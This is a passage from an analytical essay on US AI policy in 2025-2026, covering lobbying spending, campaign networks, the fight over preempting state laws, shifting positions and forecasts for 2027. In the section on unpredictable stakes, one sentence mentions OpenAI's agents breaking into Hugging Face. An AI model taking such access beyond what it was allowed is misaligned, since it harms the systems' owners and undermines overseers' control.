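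Public attention also rose during the campaign. In a survey that Rogelberg cited in June, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The questions are too different to measure the change, because a voter could rank AI tenth and still call it a major factor. But campaigners on both sides acted as if the subject had become dangerous, and both networks largely stayed out of general elections.

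### Lobbying totals that hide the disagreement

Lobbying in Washington has grown too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts almost $130 million in payments to outside lobbying firms for AI-related work in 2025. The count includes filings that also cover other subjects, and its search terms include "self-driving" and "robotics". The count leaves out lobbying that companies report themselves.

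Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in 2025. Meta spent $26 million of that. In the first half of 2026, a slightly different set of 11 companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million, 10% more than a year earlier.

The AI specialists spend less than Meta, but their spending is growing faster.

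| Company | 2025 | January to September 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | Over $5.6 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | About $3.7 million | $1.53 million |
| Nvidia | $5 million to $6 million | $6.04 million | $2.15 million |

The 2026 totals for Anthropic and OpenAI are sums of quarterly figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia reports under a different accounting rule, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with theirs.

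Anthropic and Nvidia spent almost the same amount on lobbying in the third quarter, but they disagree on one of the biggest questions, export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic supports tighter controls, while Nvidia sells the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months in 2025 persuading the administration to allow some sales to China. A combined total for the industry would not show this disagreement.

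Of the two campaign networks, Public First reports spending more than Leading the Future. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim is closer to the truth for political money in general. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million.

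The field also has many more interested parties than developers, so Olson's small group is small only if it is limited to the companies that build the models. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against AI training, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. A songwriters' society paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

### Republicans against a Republican White House

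The long fight over preemption is the best test of whether the parties have settled positions. Republican leaders first proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Nearly all senators were on the same side, so the vote can't be used to place them on a left-right scale. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without offering federal rules in their place. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, described the bipartisan objection as one to "preempting with nothing". Senators who voted against the moratorium could still disagree about whether to replace state laws with federal rules.

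Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a four-page framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's.

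Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one based on notifying people. It did so before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Colorado's governor had wanted to change the law for two years.

There is a reasonable case for national rules. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) argues that a patchwork of new state duties would make it impossible to build products that comply everywhere, and that the White House framework would still let states enforce general laws and control where data centres go. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster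 AI adoption, which CCIA's economist assumed rather than measured, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

Some of the firmest opposition came from Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative and former Google employee, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but defying the White House on AI didn't prevent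 him from winning.

Others shared his position. In March the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative coalition whose policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, announced that it would spend at least $10 million in 2026 campaigning for AI safeguards (Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026)). Public First Action backed Marsha Blackburn, who had opposed barring state AI laws, for governor of Tennessee. On the other side, Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

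Conservative principles can support either side of the debate over a federal ban on state AI rules. A Republican who wants government to leave business alone will dislike fifty sets of rules, while one who wants Washington to leave the states alone will dislike the ban, even though both could have the same ideology score.

Congress has since moved toward a compromise, and then partly away from it. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations,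 and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

On 19 November, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. This works like the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed but not undercut. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

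A floor is easy to explain but can be hard to apply. Suppose the federal law requires incident reports within 15 days and an annual audit, while a state requires reports within three days but no audit. The state law protects the public better on reporting and worse on audits. A court could compare the laws point by point and require both the three-day deadline and the audit, or compare them as a whole and apply only one. Companies have a lot to gain from how the bill words this rule, which few voters will ever hear about.

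### Changes of position

Many participants have also changed their minds, or at least their public positions.

| Who | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 16 May 2023: tells a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license the most capable models | 8 May 2025: tells a Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous |
| Anthropic | February 2026: funds a campaign for safeguards and transparency | 21 July 2026: calls transparency alone "insufficient" and wants governments to be able to block dangerous models |
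| Greg Brockman | Earlier in 2026: gives Leading the Future $25 million and plans to give as much again | September 2026: withdraws the second donation |
| Ron Conway, investor | By the end of 2025: a donor to Leading the Future | Mid-October 2026: says he will not donate again |
| Lori Trahan | 23 July 2026: co-sponsors a bill that blocks new state duties in three areas | 19 November 2026: proposes to let stricter state laws stand |

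These changes point to different causes. Trahan had to bargain with a Republican majority in July and did not expect to in November, so her beliefs may not have changed. Brockman withdrew after an outcry from OpenAI's staff, which is better evidence of pressure inside the company than of his opinion of regulation. Anthropic's stated reason was technical. Earlier in the year, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

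Leading the Future's candidates have also been unpredictable. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, now calls for federal guardrails. Bischof and colleagues treated donations as a sign of a settled relationship between a politician and an industry, but in AI a donor may be guessing what a politician will think.

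Participants can reverse their positions, so it is risky to classify anyone by a single statement. A researcher who classified OpenAI as favouring licensing in 2023 and used that classification to interpret its lobbying in 2025 would get the company's position backwards.

### Stakes that companies can't foresee

A company that doesn't know whether a rule will help or hurt it can reverse its position without changing its principles. For example, a hypothetical licensing rule might gain a developer $100 million by keeping out rivals if it stays among the leaders, but cost it $100 million if it falls behind. A developer that thinks the two outcomes are equally likely has an expected gain of zero.

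Let q be the developer's estimate of its chance of staying ahead. Its expected stake, in millions of dollars, is

B = 100q − 100(1 − q) = 200q − 100

With a 5% chance of changing the rule and a lobbying cost of $1 million, as in the earlier examples, lobbying pays only if the developer stands to gain or lose more than $20 million from the rule. The developer therefore lobbies for the rule if q is above 60%, against it if q is below 40%, and not at all in between. One disappointing model could shift q enough to make the developer switch sides.

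AI developers have to guess what their competitive position will be when a rule takes effect, in an industry where the best model can change within weeks. Banks in 2009 didn't have to guess, because they already owned the assets whose value was in dispute.

Events also change what companies lobby about. In the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted officials about cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. When a company can't predict which rule will matter next, it makes sense to pay for general access to officials. Its lobbying would then appear in the records as broad and steady, not closely tied to any one provision.

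### The comparison with crypto

The cryptocurrency industry is also young and fast-moving, with a few large companies such as Coinbase and Ripple. It put much of its political money into one network, Fairshake, whose model Leading the Future copied. Fairshake spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections and supported candidates from both parties. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, and made progress on a wider bill that large crypto companies favoured.

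| Case | Young and fast-moving | Common position | Result in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and fair value, 2009 | No | Yes | A looser accounting rule within weeks |
| Crypto, 2024–2025 | Yes | Mostly | A stablecoin law |
| AI, 2025–2026 | Yes | No | Neither preemption nor a federal safety law |

Crypto was also a young, fast-moving industry with few firms, but it was not divided, so conflicting interests are the most likely reason the AI industry's political spending is. Anthropic already tests and reports on its models extensively, so rules requiring this would cost it less than a rival that does not. It may also win customers by taking danger seriously, and its founders may sincerely believe what they say. Any of these would set it against companies that want fewer rules.

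But three cases are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in other ways. Crypto companies wanted Congress to recognise their products, while much of the AI debate is about restraining AI. The public also cares far more about AI than about crypto. The speed of the field may still matter indirectly, because it keeps changing which companies are ahead and therefore what each one wants.

Unity didn't protect the crypto industry in the 2026 midterms. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. The industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. Division among developers therefore can't be the main reason Leading the Future lost the races it spent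 heavily on, because crypto's united lobby lost the same kind of race on the same night, when Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

### Is the disorder temporary?

An industry's first years may be a poor guide to its later politics. On this view, legislators and companies are still finding out where their interests lie, and once they know, the politics of AI will resemble those of banking. Parties will take opposing sides, voters and donors will divide along the same lines, and companies will find they have more in common with each other than with their critics.

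The evidence for this goes beyond the growing partisanship of state AI votes up to 2022. Many Democrats campaigned against the AI industry in 2026, and the largest donors with AI interests gave mostly to Republicans. Conway was Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, so his departure left it looking more Republican than it had intended. If attacking the industry wins elections for Democrats, they have a good reason to do it again.

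Companies have also begun to agree on some things, and they may unite behind mild rules once they lose the argument for having none. Six of them signed the White House Accord, and the antitrust protection OpenAI is lobbying for would make further cooperation easier. Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). At a debate in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

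Equally recent evidence supports the other side. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Revelations about Nvidia's dealings with China have strengthened a push for tighter export controls, which the leaders of both parties in the House support. In a 2025 Pew survey, almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, so Republican politicians who defend the industry have no obvious support among their own voters for doing so.

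The prediction of maturity combines two claims, that parties will divide over AI and that developers will stop fighting each other. The first could happen without the second, and this currently looks more likely than both happening together. Election results give politicians a quick reason to take sides, but nothing comparable is pushing Anthropic and Nvidia toward agreement on chips.

### Predictions for 2027

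The two views make different predictions about the next Congress, which Democrats will control with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

| | If the field is maturing | If the disorder lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on a federal AI bill | Most Democrats on one side, most Republicans on the other | Large minorities of both parties break ranks |
| Republicans who defend state laws | They go quiet or accept preemption | They keep opposing their leaders |
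| Developers | They support one federal text and lobby for it together | They back competing texts or amendments |
| Campaign groups | They start to support the same candidates for 2028 | They raise money to defeat each other's |
| After another serious incident | Politicians and companies repeat their existing positions | Several change them again |

The party difference score used for state votes can make the first row more precise. The score is 0.75 if 95% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans vote for a bill, and 0.3 if 75% and 45% do. A run of scores near 0.75 would support the view that the field is maturing.

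A partisan vote would still need careful interpretation, because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican is president, and Republicans might oppose a Democratic AI bill mainly to support Trump. A law that passes will also look more bipartisan than the debate around it, because Democrats will usually need Republican votes to pass it. If every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, on current numbers, 31 House Republicans.

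Utah offers a cleaner test because Republicans control the legislature, so opposition to a Democratic majority can't explain how they vote. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the coming session, this time as a senator. If Republicans pass it against the White House's wishes, the party's division over AI will have lasted past the election. If they drop it again, that would support the maturity view if they had changed their minds about state regulation, but not if they feared losing federal money.
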